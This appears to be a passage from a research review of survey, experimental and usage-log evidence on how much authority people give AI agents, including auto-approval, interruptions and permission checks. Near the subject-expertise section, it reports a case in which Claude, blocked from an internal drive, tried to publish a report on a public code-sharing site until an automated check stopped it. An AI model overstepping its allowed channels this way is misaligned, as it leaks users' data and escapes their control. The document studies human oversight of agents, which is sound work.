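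Compared with the pessimistic information, the optimistic information raised founders' ratings of AI's ability by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4. If the information affected willingness only by changing beliefs, each extra point of belief added about 0.8 points of willingness, which is a large effect. But differences in belief accounted for only a minority of the differences in willingness. Among founders who thought AI matched a skilled person on about half of enquiries, some were much more willing than others to let it work alone.

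These findings are compatible. Two founders might both think AI can handle half of enquiries well, while one is 20% likely to delegate to it and the other 70%. If good news makes each of them 4 percentage points more likely to delegate, they are still 50 points apart.

Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Most of the founders ran software companies, and 66% of the companies sold something with a generative AI component. On average, the founders gave a 74% chance of delegating to a person working with AI, 42% to a person alone and 39% to AI alone. They were happy to have AI do much of the work as long as someone could stop a bad reply.

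The scenario was hypothetical, and founders of technology startups are unusual managers. Founders who had formally built AI into their workflows reported much greater labour savings than founders whose staff used it informally. They may have delegated more because they expected more from AI, or learned what it could do by delegating.

### Reasons to hold back from a capable agent

The founders' experiment doesn't show why people who agree about an AI system's ability might differ in their willingness to delegate to it. Wonder may make some of them more willing, as Tully and colleagues proposed, but several other motives could lead someone to refuse an agent they expect to do well.

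Enjoyment of the work also affects the decision to delegate. A programmer who likes designing software but hates writing tests may delegate only the tests, even if an agent would do both well. The research described in *Delegating or Doing?* suggests that enjoyment may have less influence than trust, and it is unlikely to matter much to a founder whose staff answer the customers' emails.

People may also want to stay in charge, like the students in *Assistant or Actor?*. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, more self-confident people delegated less, which could reflect the same wish, or they may have expected to get the answer right. Researchers could separate these explanations by counting how often people answered for themselves even though they thought the AI was more likely to be right. If people did this often, it would suggest that they valued control, or enjoyed the task, enough to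 give up some of the bonus.

People who are held responsible for an agent's mistakes can have good reason not to delegate, even when delegating would be better for their organisation. If an employee has an agent tidy the shared drive, the company gets most of the benefit from the afternoon saved, but the employee takes much of the blame if the agent deletes a contract. A founder gets more of the benefit but still has to answer to customers who are angry about a mistake. Responsibility could also encourage delegation, if someone hands an unpopular decision to an agent so that they can blame it.

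People who face the same costs and agree on the risk can still disagree about whether to delegate, because some mind losses more than others do. Suppose the agent would save $200 worth of time, but a deleted contract would cost $20,000. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally should delegate if the chance of losing the contract is below 1% (200 ÷ 20,000). Someone who minds losing a dollar 2.5 times as much as they like gaining one should delegate only if the chance is below 0.4%. If both think the chance is 0.5%, the first will delegate and the second will refuse.

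Evidence that the agent is more reliable could change the second person's mind, but so could knowing how to set up a backup. If restoring a deleted contract costs only $500, the first person should delegate as long as the chance of a deletion is below 40%, and the second as long as it is below 16%.

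## What surveys show about who uses agents and what they allow

In Colaiacovo and Koning's experiment, founders imagined handing their customer service to AI, while several surveys from 2026 covered what people already do with AI. People in technical jobs use agents a lot, but most still want to approve the changes an agent makes. It is harder to tell whether technical knowledge explains either pattern, because hardly any of the surveys measured that knowledge.

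### Who uses AI agents

*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides the most representative figures for American workers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so people couldn't sign up just because AI interests them. Among workers who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for that work, while 46% of those who analyse data and 25% of those who maintain records used it for theirs.

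Most of these workers had AI do only part of the task. Of the people who design software, 10% had AI do most or all of the work, which is fewer than one in five of the 57% who used it. For each of the other nine tasks, the share was below 7%. The 10% is a rough estimate because only a minority of the 1,106 workers surveyed are likely to design software.

The "one in five" in the title is the 20% of respondents who said AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. In some cases, a manager may have decided to make the switch. Epoch AI also asked about AI in general, so a worker who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot counts the same as one who lets an agent edit the file. Workers used 66% of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, but that doesn't show how carefully they read it.

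Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School and a team at Perplexity studied the use of agents specifically, though only among one company's customers. They analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's browser, Comet, and its built-in assistant. According to a summary of the study by Poznań University of Economics and Business, *What did we actually start doing with AI agents?*, 28% of users worked in the digital industry and 10% each in science and finance. Users tended to be early adopters, highly educated and from rich countries. About 36% of their requests concerned productivity and workflows, and 21% concerned learning.

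The digital industry surely employs far less than 28% of the workforce in those countries, so its workers are overrepresented among Comet's users. That may be partly because they are quicker to try any new browser.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) covers a more technical group. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey. Daily use was highest among software architects (52%) and senior executives (50%), followed by developers (40%), students (38%) and academic researchers (28%).

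Executives presumably know less about how agents work than the developers they employ, so knowledge doesn't explain that order well. Chance might explain some of it, because the published percentages are consistent with groups as small as 27 architects and 14 executives.

The near-doubling since 2025 is also uncertain because it compares a small survey with a much larger one. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also explains that people choose whether to take part in the large annual survey, which Stack Overflow promotes mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

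The latest annual survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Even with that many responses, the respondents may not be typical. Stack Overflow also reworded its main question about AI. It used to ask developers whether they used AI tools in their "development process", and now asks about "AI tools or AI agents" in their role at work, so the new wording could explain some of any change between 2025 and 2026.

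### What developers let agents do

In the April survey, 63% of technologists rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended, and 60% of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved system changes. Architects were the most likely to use agents every day, but were also more worried than most about accuracy and security.

The 63% leaves up to 37% who let agents run unattended more often than "rarely". It probably excludes people who don't use agents, since Stack Overflow introduces the result as being about "agentic users". If it included them, the 41% who don't use agents would account for most of the 63%, and only about 37% of actual users would be keeping agents under watch (22 ÷ 59).

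Default settings may also explain some of this caution. About half of the respondents who ran a single agent used Claude Code, which did not yet use auto-approval by default in April, so some of them may have blocked unapproved changes just by leaving the settings alone.

People who build products with language models also tend to keep a person overseeing their agents. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) describes the 2026 AI Engineering Survey, which had 1,053 responses. Among teams that used agents, 90% let them write data, which means creating or changing records. This includes 65% that allowed it only with a person in the loop and 25% that gave agents full autonomy.

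These teams probably know more about agents than most developers do, but a team's rules also reflect what its managers, lawyers and customers will accept. An "AI engineer" usually builds on existing models and may know little about how to train one. Stack Overflow's April report doesn't separate machine-learning engineers or security specialists from other developers. Security specialists would be especially useful to compare, because they should know more than other developers about attacks such as prompt injection, but not necessarily more about how models work.

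Meyers cites a Deloitte survey of 501 US business and IT leaders in which 61% expected most of their organisation's agents to be largely autonomous within four years. But 70% said their organisation couldn't yet adequately trust and govern agents.

Sometimes the choice of product determines how much authority an agent gets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of the technical and safety features of agents already in use, rates Comet among the most autonomous. Once a user has started a task, Comet continues without asking for approval, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. Two equally knowledgeable and cautious people could therefore delegate different amounts of authority just by choosing different products. Everyone in Yang's study who gave Comet a task also gave it some authority, whether or not they had thought about it.

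### What people would hand over in everyday life

Wheeler and colleagues asked about private life as well as work. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults each rated nine tasks drawn at random from a list of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they said how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. They answered "the entire amount" in 15% of cases and "none" in 16%.

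People were most willing to hand over travel and communication tasks, which averaged 2.40 and 2.37 on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). They were least willing to hand over mental health tasks, which averaged 1.51. Work tasks, such as processing expenses and reviewing job applicants, averaged 1.96. Personal finance divided people more than most areas, with 17% of answers in favor of handing over the entire task and 19% in favor of handing over none of it.

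Trust was the strongest predictor of how much of the task people wanted the agent to do. Other things being equal, people who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted to delegate 0.47 points more, and those who had already used AI for the same task wanted to delegate 0.16 points more.

Wheeler and colleagues measured AI knowledge with a single question asking people how knowledgeable they considered themselves. The answers didn't significantly predict how much people wanted to hand over, and neither did familiarity with language models or how often people used them. Experience using AI for a particular task may therefore matter more than general experience with AI, although people may have tried AI first on the tasks they most wanted to be rid of.

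The free-text answers show more about how much authority people wanted to give agents. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", and another wanted an agent to cancel subscriptions and provide proof that it had. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work and a person keeps control of the important decisions.

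The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person. Far more asked for AI to help or work alongside them (66%) or to carry out the task itself (48%), and some asked for both. The question was about how AI should do the task, and many people may assume that an agent will check with them. The true share who want to approve what an agent does is therefore probably well above 8.8%, but these answers can't show by how much.

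Meyers reports that Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults a more direct question in March, about a hypothetical medical AI proven to read scans more accurately than people do. Even so, 81% preferred AI and a human together, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone. Like the startup founders, most respondents wanted more than evidence of ability before letting AI work unsupervised.

### Do technical people allow more than others?

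Most developers withhold full authority from agents, but they could still be giving more of it than other people do. The surveys are hard to compare on this because each one asked about something different:

| Who answered | What they allowed, or would allow | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who design software (Epoch AI) | AI does most or all of that task | 10% |
| Developers and other professionals (Stack Overflow) | Agents run entirely unattended more often than "rarely" | Up to 37% |
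| AI engineering teams that use agents (Meyers) | Agents write data with full autonomy | 25% |
| US adults who had used AI (Wheeler and colleagues) | AI does the entire task | 15% of answers |
| Readers of a technology newsletter (Meyers) | An agent on their work PC has broad access and asks only before sensitive actions | 3.5% |

The engineers and developers look much more permissive than the newsletter readers, but the difference may come from the questions. The readers were thinking about their own work computers, while an engineering team may let an agent write only to a test database. The newsletter's poll was also voluntary, so it may have attracted people with strong feelings about the subject.

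Only Epoch AI asked the same question of people doing technical and nontechnical work. The share who had AI do most or all of a task was a little higher for software design than for anything else. That could be because people who design software understand AI better, or because AI is better at software, where automated tests make its mistakes easier to find.

### Reading and deleting

People's survey answers may differ from what they do with an agent. *Delegating or Doing?* describes an experiment that recorded how 73 undergraduates each completed 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts, such as viewing a list of roles, creating a post, updating a profile, or finding and deleting a user. One group of 23 did everything by hand, a second group of 25 could also ask an AI assistant to carry out the actions, and a third group of 25 was told to rely on the assistant as much as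 possible.

The students with an assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task both for reading records and for deleting them, although people who match authority to risk should hand over less of the deleting. The averages were 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for updating them, and the differences between the four kinds of task weren't statistically significant (p = .086).

The researchers call this result inconclusive, and there are several reasons to agree:

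- They counted messages, which is a crude measure of delegation. A student who sends three messages to make sure the right post will go looks more reliant on the assistant than one who sends a single careless command.
- The students had little to lose. The researchers had built the site for the experiment and told them what to delete.
- To delete a post, the students first had to find it. That makes an assistant more useful, which could have cancelled out any extra caution.
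- One of the three updating tasks came first of all, when some students may not yet have thought of using the assistant. This may be why the average for updates was the lowest.

An employee whose shared drive holds ten years of contracts would have much more reason to be careful. Still, the researchers sensibly advise designers not to rely on users to avoid destructive actions, and to build confirmation steps, previews and an undo function into the agent.

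About half of the variation in how much students used the assistant came from differences between the students, while differences between tasks were far less clear. Even some students who were told to rely on it hardly used it. They may have seen little point, because having an assistant saved clicks but didn't make students significantly faster.

The researchers suspect that the differences arise because some people are generally more inclined to trust machines. They didn't measure trust or knowledge of AI, so technical understanding could also explain part of the differences. The students were probably too similar in age and education to show its full effect.

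### Differences between countries

Where people live may affect their willingness to delegate as much as any personal trait researchers have measured. In Yankouskaya and colleagues' data from 35 countries, the share of people who would let an AI doctor diagnose them ranged from 26% to 71%, depending on the country.

Some of that gap exists because people in different countries have different outlooks on life. The researchers therefore estimated how willing a man with average levels of optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety, loneliness and trust in online information would be in each country. The highest and lowest estimates were still nearly 30 percentage points apart.

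By comparison, trust in online information, the strongest personal predictor, made a difference of 24 points on the question about doctors, between people one standard deviation below the average and people one standard deviation above it. (The published description of the trust scale contradicts itself about which end means more trust, so this result needs some caution.)

The adjustment didn't include knowledge of AI, because the survey didn't measure it. National differences in understanding could therefore account for some of the 30 points. Differences in how readily people agree with survey statements could also contribute, since agreeing with any of the four statements meant accepting AI. Online surveys also tend to reach educated people in cities, probably more so in poorer countries. Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that the survey's design wasn't suited to explaining why countries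 differ.

The countries most willing to give AI these roles mostly don't seem to be the ones that use it most. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China ranked towards the top in willingness, and France, Sweden and the UK towards the bottom, but the studies Stein reviews found that people in countries with higher GDP per person use Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity more. Tully and colleagues' comparison of 27 countries also found more enthusiasm for AI where AI talent was scarcer.

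This contrast may have little to do with understanding. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to accept an AI doctor where human doctors are hard to find. The usage figures come from American platforms, so they will miss much of the AI use in countries such as China. The answers about willingness date from July and August 2023, before agents were widely available, and aren't about software that edits files.

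### Occupation as a stand-in for knowledge

None of these surveys tested what people know about AI. Apart from the self-rating in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, the closest measure of knowledge is a person's job, but jobs differ in many other ways. Developers, for example, do work that suits agents because they can usually test the results and restore an earlier version of the code. Their employers may also pay for agents or require developers to use them.

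In Stack Overflow's figures, daily use of agents was 55% in financial technology and 50% in media and advertising, but 44% in software development. People in advertising are unlikely to understand agents better than software developers do, so the kind of work or pressure from employers probably explains more of the difference than knowledge does.

Gender could also create a misleading link between technical understanding and willingness to delegate, as it can when researchers compare AI specialists with the public. Most developers are men, and in the 35-country survey men were more willing than women to let an AI doctor diagnose them (49% versus 35%, after adjustment).

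Several of the organisations behind the surveys have a commercial interest in the results. Perplexity makes the browser it studied. The AI Engineering Survey came from Notion and Vercel, which sell AI products, and Amplify Partners, which invests in technology companies. Stack Overflow gains more if AI still seems to need human expertise. On the page for *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), it advertises its archive of "verified, technical knowledge" as a way to improve AI's performance and trustworthiness.

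These interests probably affect the headlines more than the numbers. "Agents on a leash" is a fair title for a report in which 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run unattended, but a company selling agents could have emphasized the other 37%.

A survey that tested knowledge directly wouldn't have to be very large. Researchers could give agent users a short test of how agents work and ask them all one question about permissions, such as whether they let an agent delete files without asking first. Suppose 37% of the lower-scoring half and 47% of the higher-scoring half said yes. A random sample of about 760 agent users would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Stack Overflow's April survey, though not a random sample, already reached about 650.

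## How practice and subject expertise change the freedom users give

Usage logs record what people actually let an agent do, rather than what they say in surveys. The most detailed logs come from Claude Code. People who have used it more let it act without approval more often, and people who know more about the task get more work out of each instruction. Neither result is about knowledge of language models. It is also unclear how much practice or subject expertise causes these differences, because people who use an agent hundreds of times were probably keener on it from the start.

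### From approving to watching

In its February study, Anthropic looked at people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Among those with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran under full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

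Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. An employee who approves each deletion on a shared drive can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they rarely need to interrupt. Under auto-approval the agent doesn't ask, so the employee can prevent a bad deletion only by watching and stepping in.

That change probably doesn't account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people always interrupted at one rate under auto-approval and at another rate without it, and that turns were spread evenly across sessions. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approval rose from 20% to 40%, the two rates would have to be 21% and 1%:

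new users: 0.20 × 21% + 0.80 × 1% = 5%

experienced users: 0.40 × 21% + 0.60 × 1% = 9%

A difference that large seems unlikely. Experienced users probably interrupt more in both kinds of session, perhaps because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic suggests.

Experienced users' turns may also be longer. If the average turn grew from 5 actions to 10 while interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, interruptions would fall from 10 to 9 per 1,000 actions. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

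Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions like these can only partly replace approval prompts, because a prompt lets the user stop a harmful action before it happens.

Anthropic's own staff, many of whom know a lot about language models, went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff were gaining practice, but the agent was also improving, so either could explain the drop in interventions.

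### How closely experienced users watch

Independent logs show fewer interruptions than Anthropic found among experienced users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate stayed stable over time, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months.

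This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Baumann and colleagues didn't separate new users from experienced ones. The two teams may also have counted differently. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse.

Interruptions are also a small part of how people steer an agent. In the independent logs, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, but they mostly waited until the agent had finished.

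Interviews suggest the same. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They planned the job with it, broke the job into small pieces and reviewed the results. One had found that an agent doesn't get back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. They also gave agents more freedom when less was at stake. One developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

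The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 developers, describes more active supervision around that time. Those developers gave agents only a few tasks at a time and didn't let them run completely on their own.

We can't tell from auto-approval whether a developer is watching the agent. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised an agent. While the agent ran, some read its reasoning and commands, and others planned the next job. One said they might "just watch YouTube".

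*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who used coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The developers' reasons for intervening were much like those in Anthropic's logs. For 65%, one reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and for 34%, one reason was that it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

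Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for the lost approvals with other precautions. These developers also tended to approve actions without looking closely when the agent did ask, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

### What subject experts hand over

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more than it corrected them.

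This rating measures subject expertise, not knowledge of language models. A senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell the agent exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile the accounts and can spot a case it gets wrong.

In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about 5 agent actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), which would raise a novice's 5 actions to only about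 7.

More actions per prompt means more delegation, but not necessarily more authority, since an expert could still approve all 12 one by one.

Anthropic came closer to measuring authority by having Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The agent took about 8 actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

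People who keep the planning decisions can still give an agent a lot of authority, because execution decisions can also do harm. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. Claude had kept to the goal of sharing the report, but its method would have leaked it.

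Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic called a session a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. The figures below compare sessions from the same month with similar work and similar users.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
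| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be nearly as useful as mastery. A background in software made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software-related occupations were verified successes, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, which could mean they are good at directing an agent. Or they may just be more likely to tell the agent that it did what they wanted, which Anthropic counts as evidence of success.

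Another study, by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, measured the programming experience of people using the coding agent Cursor. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, Sarkar found that more experienced programmers more often asked the agent to make plans or explain code, rather than write it, and were more likely to accept the code it wrote. They may have asked for better code, recognised good code more quickly, or checked it less.

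### Whether practice and expertise cause the change

Users with 750 sessions are unusual. The earliest of them signed up five months before Anthropic published its February study, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. They may have trusted the agent more than most people from the start.

The rate of auto-approval could double even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose one new user in three auto-approves half of their sessions, and the rest auto-approve 5% of theirs. The overall rate is 20%. If the cautious users quit more often, and the trusting ones come to make up four-fifths of those who remain, the rate rises to 41%. Anthropic regards the gradual increase as a sign of growing trust, but cautious users dropping out would also produce one. Anthropic could distinguish the two explanations by checking how often people who reached 750 sessions had used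 auto-approval in their first 50.

More experienced users don't always delegate more. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on how people use Anthropic's models, compared people who had joined at least six months earlier with newer users. In the chatbot, the earlier joiners were more likely to work through a task with Claude over several rounds and much less likely to give an instruction and leave the rest to Claude. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 to 4 points after adjusting for the task and other differences. Anthropic warns that these users may have been different from the start, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

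Users learning the settings could explain part of the increase in auto-approval. In February, Claude Code still asked before each action by default, so new users who wanted to give it more autonomy had to learn how. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. Counting only sessions with full auto-approval therefore understates how much authority users gave the agent.

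Experienced users may also take on longer jobs, for which step-by-step approval is impractical. In Anthropic's data on agents its customers had built, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If people take on longer jobs as they gain practice, auto-approval could rise without any increase in trust.

Experts may get more actions from each prompt because they give fuller instructions. Someone who writes down every rule for keeping contracts can leave the agent to work through a drive, while someone who gives one rule at a time has to keep coming back. Park and colleagues found support for this in 102 Reddit discussions, where developers said that a detailed plan let them stop watching the agent. One described writing a "change contract" that listed which files the agent could change, what the result should do and what the agent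 must not touch.

Such planning may not be typical. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined it as they went. People who write long posts about supervising agents are probably more methodical than most.

Claude rated users' expertise partly on how precise their directions were, and precise directions also let an agent do more before it needs help. Some of the link between expertise and actions per prompt may therefore come from how expertise was defined. Claude also judged whether each session succeeded, and it may have been more likely to rate a user as an expert when the work went well. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

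Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits when people hand over more work. It also uses the February results to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It has since let three outside groups study its usage data. According to Anthropic, one of them, at Stanford, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, which broadly agrees with Anthropic's own figure for planning decisions. But Claude did the labelling in that study too, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check the labels. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is working on a study that overlaps with Anthropic's research on expertise, but has released only early results, about how much time agents save.

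### How much depends on the person

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers are fairly consistent across activities in how much freedom they give agents. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave an agent in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. Even in testing, where agents got high autonomy most often, 12% of developers supervised closely, while 13% let the agent work independently in planning, where high autonomy was least common.

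The remaining 70% or so includes random noise and differences in how each developer treats particular activities. One developer might supervise security work closely because their product handles medical records, while a colleague who builds games does not. The 2.1% therefore doesn't mean that developers ignore the task.

The survey can't show whether the differences between developers come from practice, knowledge or temperament. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which those with more AI experience were willing to accept more autonomy from AI, as were those with a higher tolerance for risk. People who like taking risks may try agents sooner, so some of the apparent effect of experience could come from temperament.

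Developers who knew about specific dangers tended to review agents' actions less closely. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who know about incidents may be better at telling which requests are harmless, or they may have got used to the risk. The survey didn't record whether the actions they approved were safe.

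Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, but 59% mentioned at least one of three other things: a clearer view of what the agent is doing, firmer limits on what it can do, or a way to undo its mistakes. One developer said they would give an agent broad freedom if it couldn't easily cause "a large, silent failure".

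## Whether knowledgeable users delegate the right amount

Surveys and usage logs show that some people give agents more authority than others, but they don't show who is giving the right amount. An employee who checks every file deletion an agent proposes on a shared drive might be preventing serious data loss or wasting time. That depends on how reliable the agent is, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the employee would notice one.

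### When delegation pays

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of doing a job properly. Success is worth *B* to the user, compared with not delegating the job, and a mistake that nobody stops costs *L*. If the user lets the agent work unchecked, the average value of delegating is:

unchecked: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*B* + *L*). Now suppose the user checks the work, at a cost of *c*, and stops a share *d* of the mistakes. That share is the user's catch rate. The average value becomes:

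checked: *pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time at a job worth $60. A mistake costs $1,000, and a check costs $10. Delegating without checks makes money on average if the agent succeeds more than 94.3% of the time (1,000 ÷ 1,060), so this agent is barely above the threshold.

| Supervision | Calculation | Average value per job |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $57 − $50 | $7 |
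| A check that catches half of the mistakes | $57 − $25 − $10 | $22 |
| A check that catches one mistake in ten | $57 − $45 − $10 | $2 |

Mistakes cost an average of $50 per job, so a $10 check saves money only if the user catches more than a fifth of them.

Delegating less therefore doesn't by itself mean that a user is better calibrated. For a user who catches nine in ten mistakes, this job is worth delegating if the agent succeeds at least 69% of the time. The agent must succeed 91% of the time for a user who catches half the mistakes, and about 95% for one who catches one in ten. If technical knowledge or subject expertise makes people better at checking, those people should delegate more than others do.

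Users can also go wrong by overestimating how many of the agent's mistakes they catch. Suppose the agent succeeds 93% of the time and a user believes they catch half of its mistakes. They will expect to gain about $11 per job, but if they catch only one in ten, they will lose an average of about $17 per job.

Misjudging the agent can cost even more. A user who leaves its work unchecked because they think it succeeds 95% of the time will lose $46 per job if the true rate is 90%. A user who refuses an agent that does succeed 95% of the time gives up $7 per job if they wouldn't have checked its work, and $42 if they would have checked it and caught nine in ten mistakes. If a backup cuts the cost of a mistake to $100, refusing the agent becomes the more expensive error, giving up $52 per job, and even a perfect check costs more than it saves.

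The rule simplifies by assuming that checks never stop good work, that a mistake causes no further loss once the user has caught it, and that the user minds losing a dollar as much as they like gaining one. People also rarely know *p*, *L* or *d*, so most of the evidence on whether they delegate the right amount is indirect.

### The claim that agents could do more

In its February study, Anthropic argues that users give agents too little autonomy. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise.

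One piece of evidence is how long Claude Code works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, and it rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. This suggests that better models weren't the only cause, and that the October models could already have worked for longer.

That is plausible, but the figures measure how long the agent worked, not how well. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, perhaps because most requests don't take long.

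Anthropic also compares these times with an estimate by METR, the non-profit evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Five hours is how long a person would need, and an agent might do the same work in twenty minutes.

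The 50% success rate is a bigger problem for the argument. By the rule above, an agent that fails half the time should work unchecked only if a mistake costs less than a success is worth. In the worked example, a user who left such an agent unchecked would lose an average of $470 per job. Even a user who caught nine mistakes in ten would lose an average of $30.

Other figures from the same study support the claim better. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of agent actions, but only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If users can undo most mistakes easily, some of them are probably putting more work into supervision than it saves them. But being involved "in some way" doesn't necessarily mean approving each action. A reversible mistake can also be expensive. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website, but it may already have sold a thousand items at that price.

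People may also delegate too little because they are slow to change their opinions of AI. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people changed their opinion of an AI system only about half as much as the evidence justified. If agents improve faster than opinions change, many users will rely on an outdated view of what agents can do.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a claim similar to Anthropic's, that AI can already do more than people ask of it. All three companies earn more when people delegate more.

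The claim also doesn't establish whether knowledgeable users delegate closer to the right amount. People with more practice use auto-approval more often. They are probably closer to the right amount if most users are too cautious, but may be further from it if agents still make many serious mistakes.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's August figures, by contrast, seem to indicate over-delegation. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode with no such prompts.

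However, an approval rate doesn't show what share of harmful actions users reject. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, ten of them for harmful actions, and reject 30. They may have stopped all ten harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, or they may have rejected 30 harmless actions and allowed all ten harmful ones. Someone who read each prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe.

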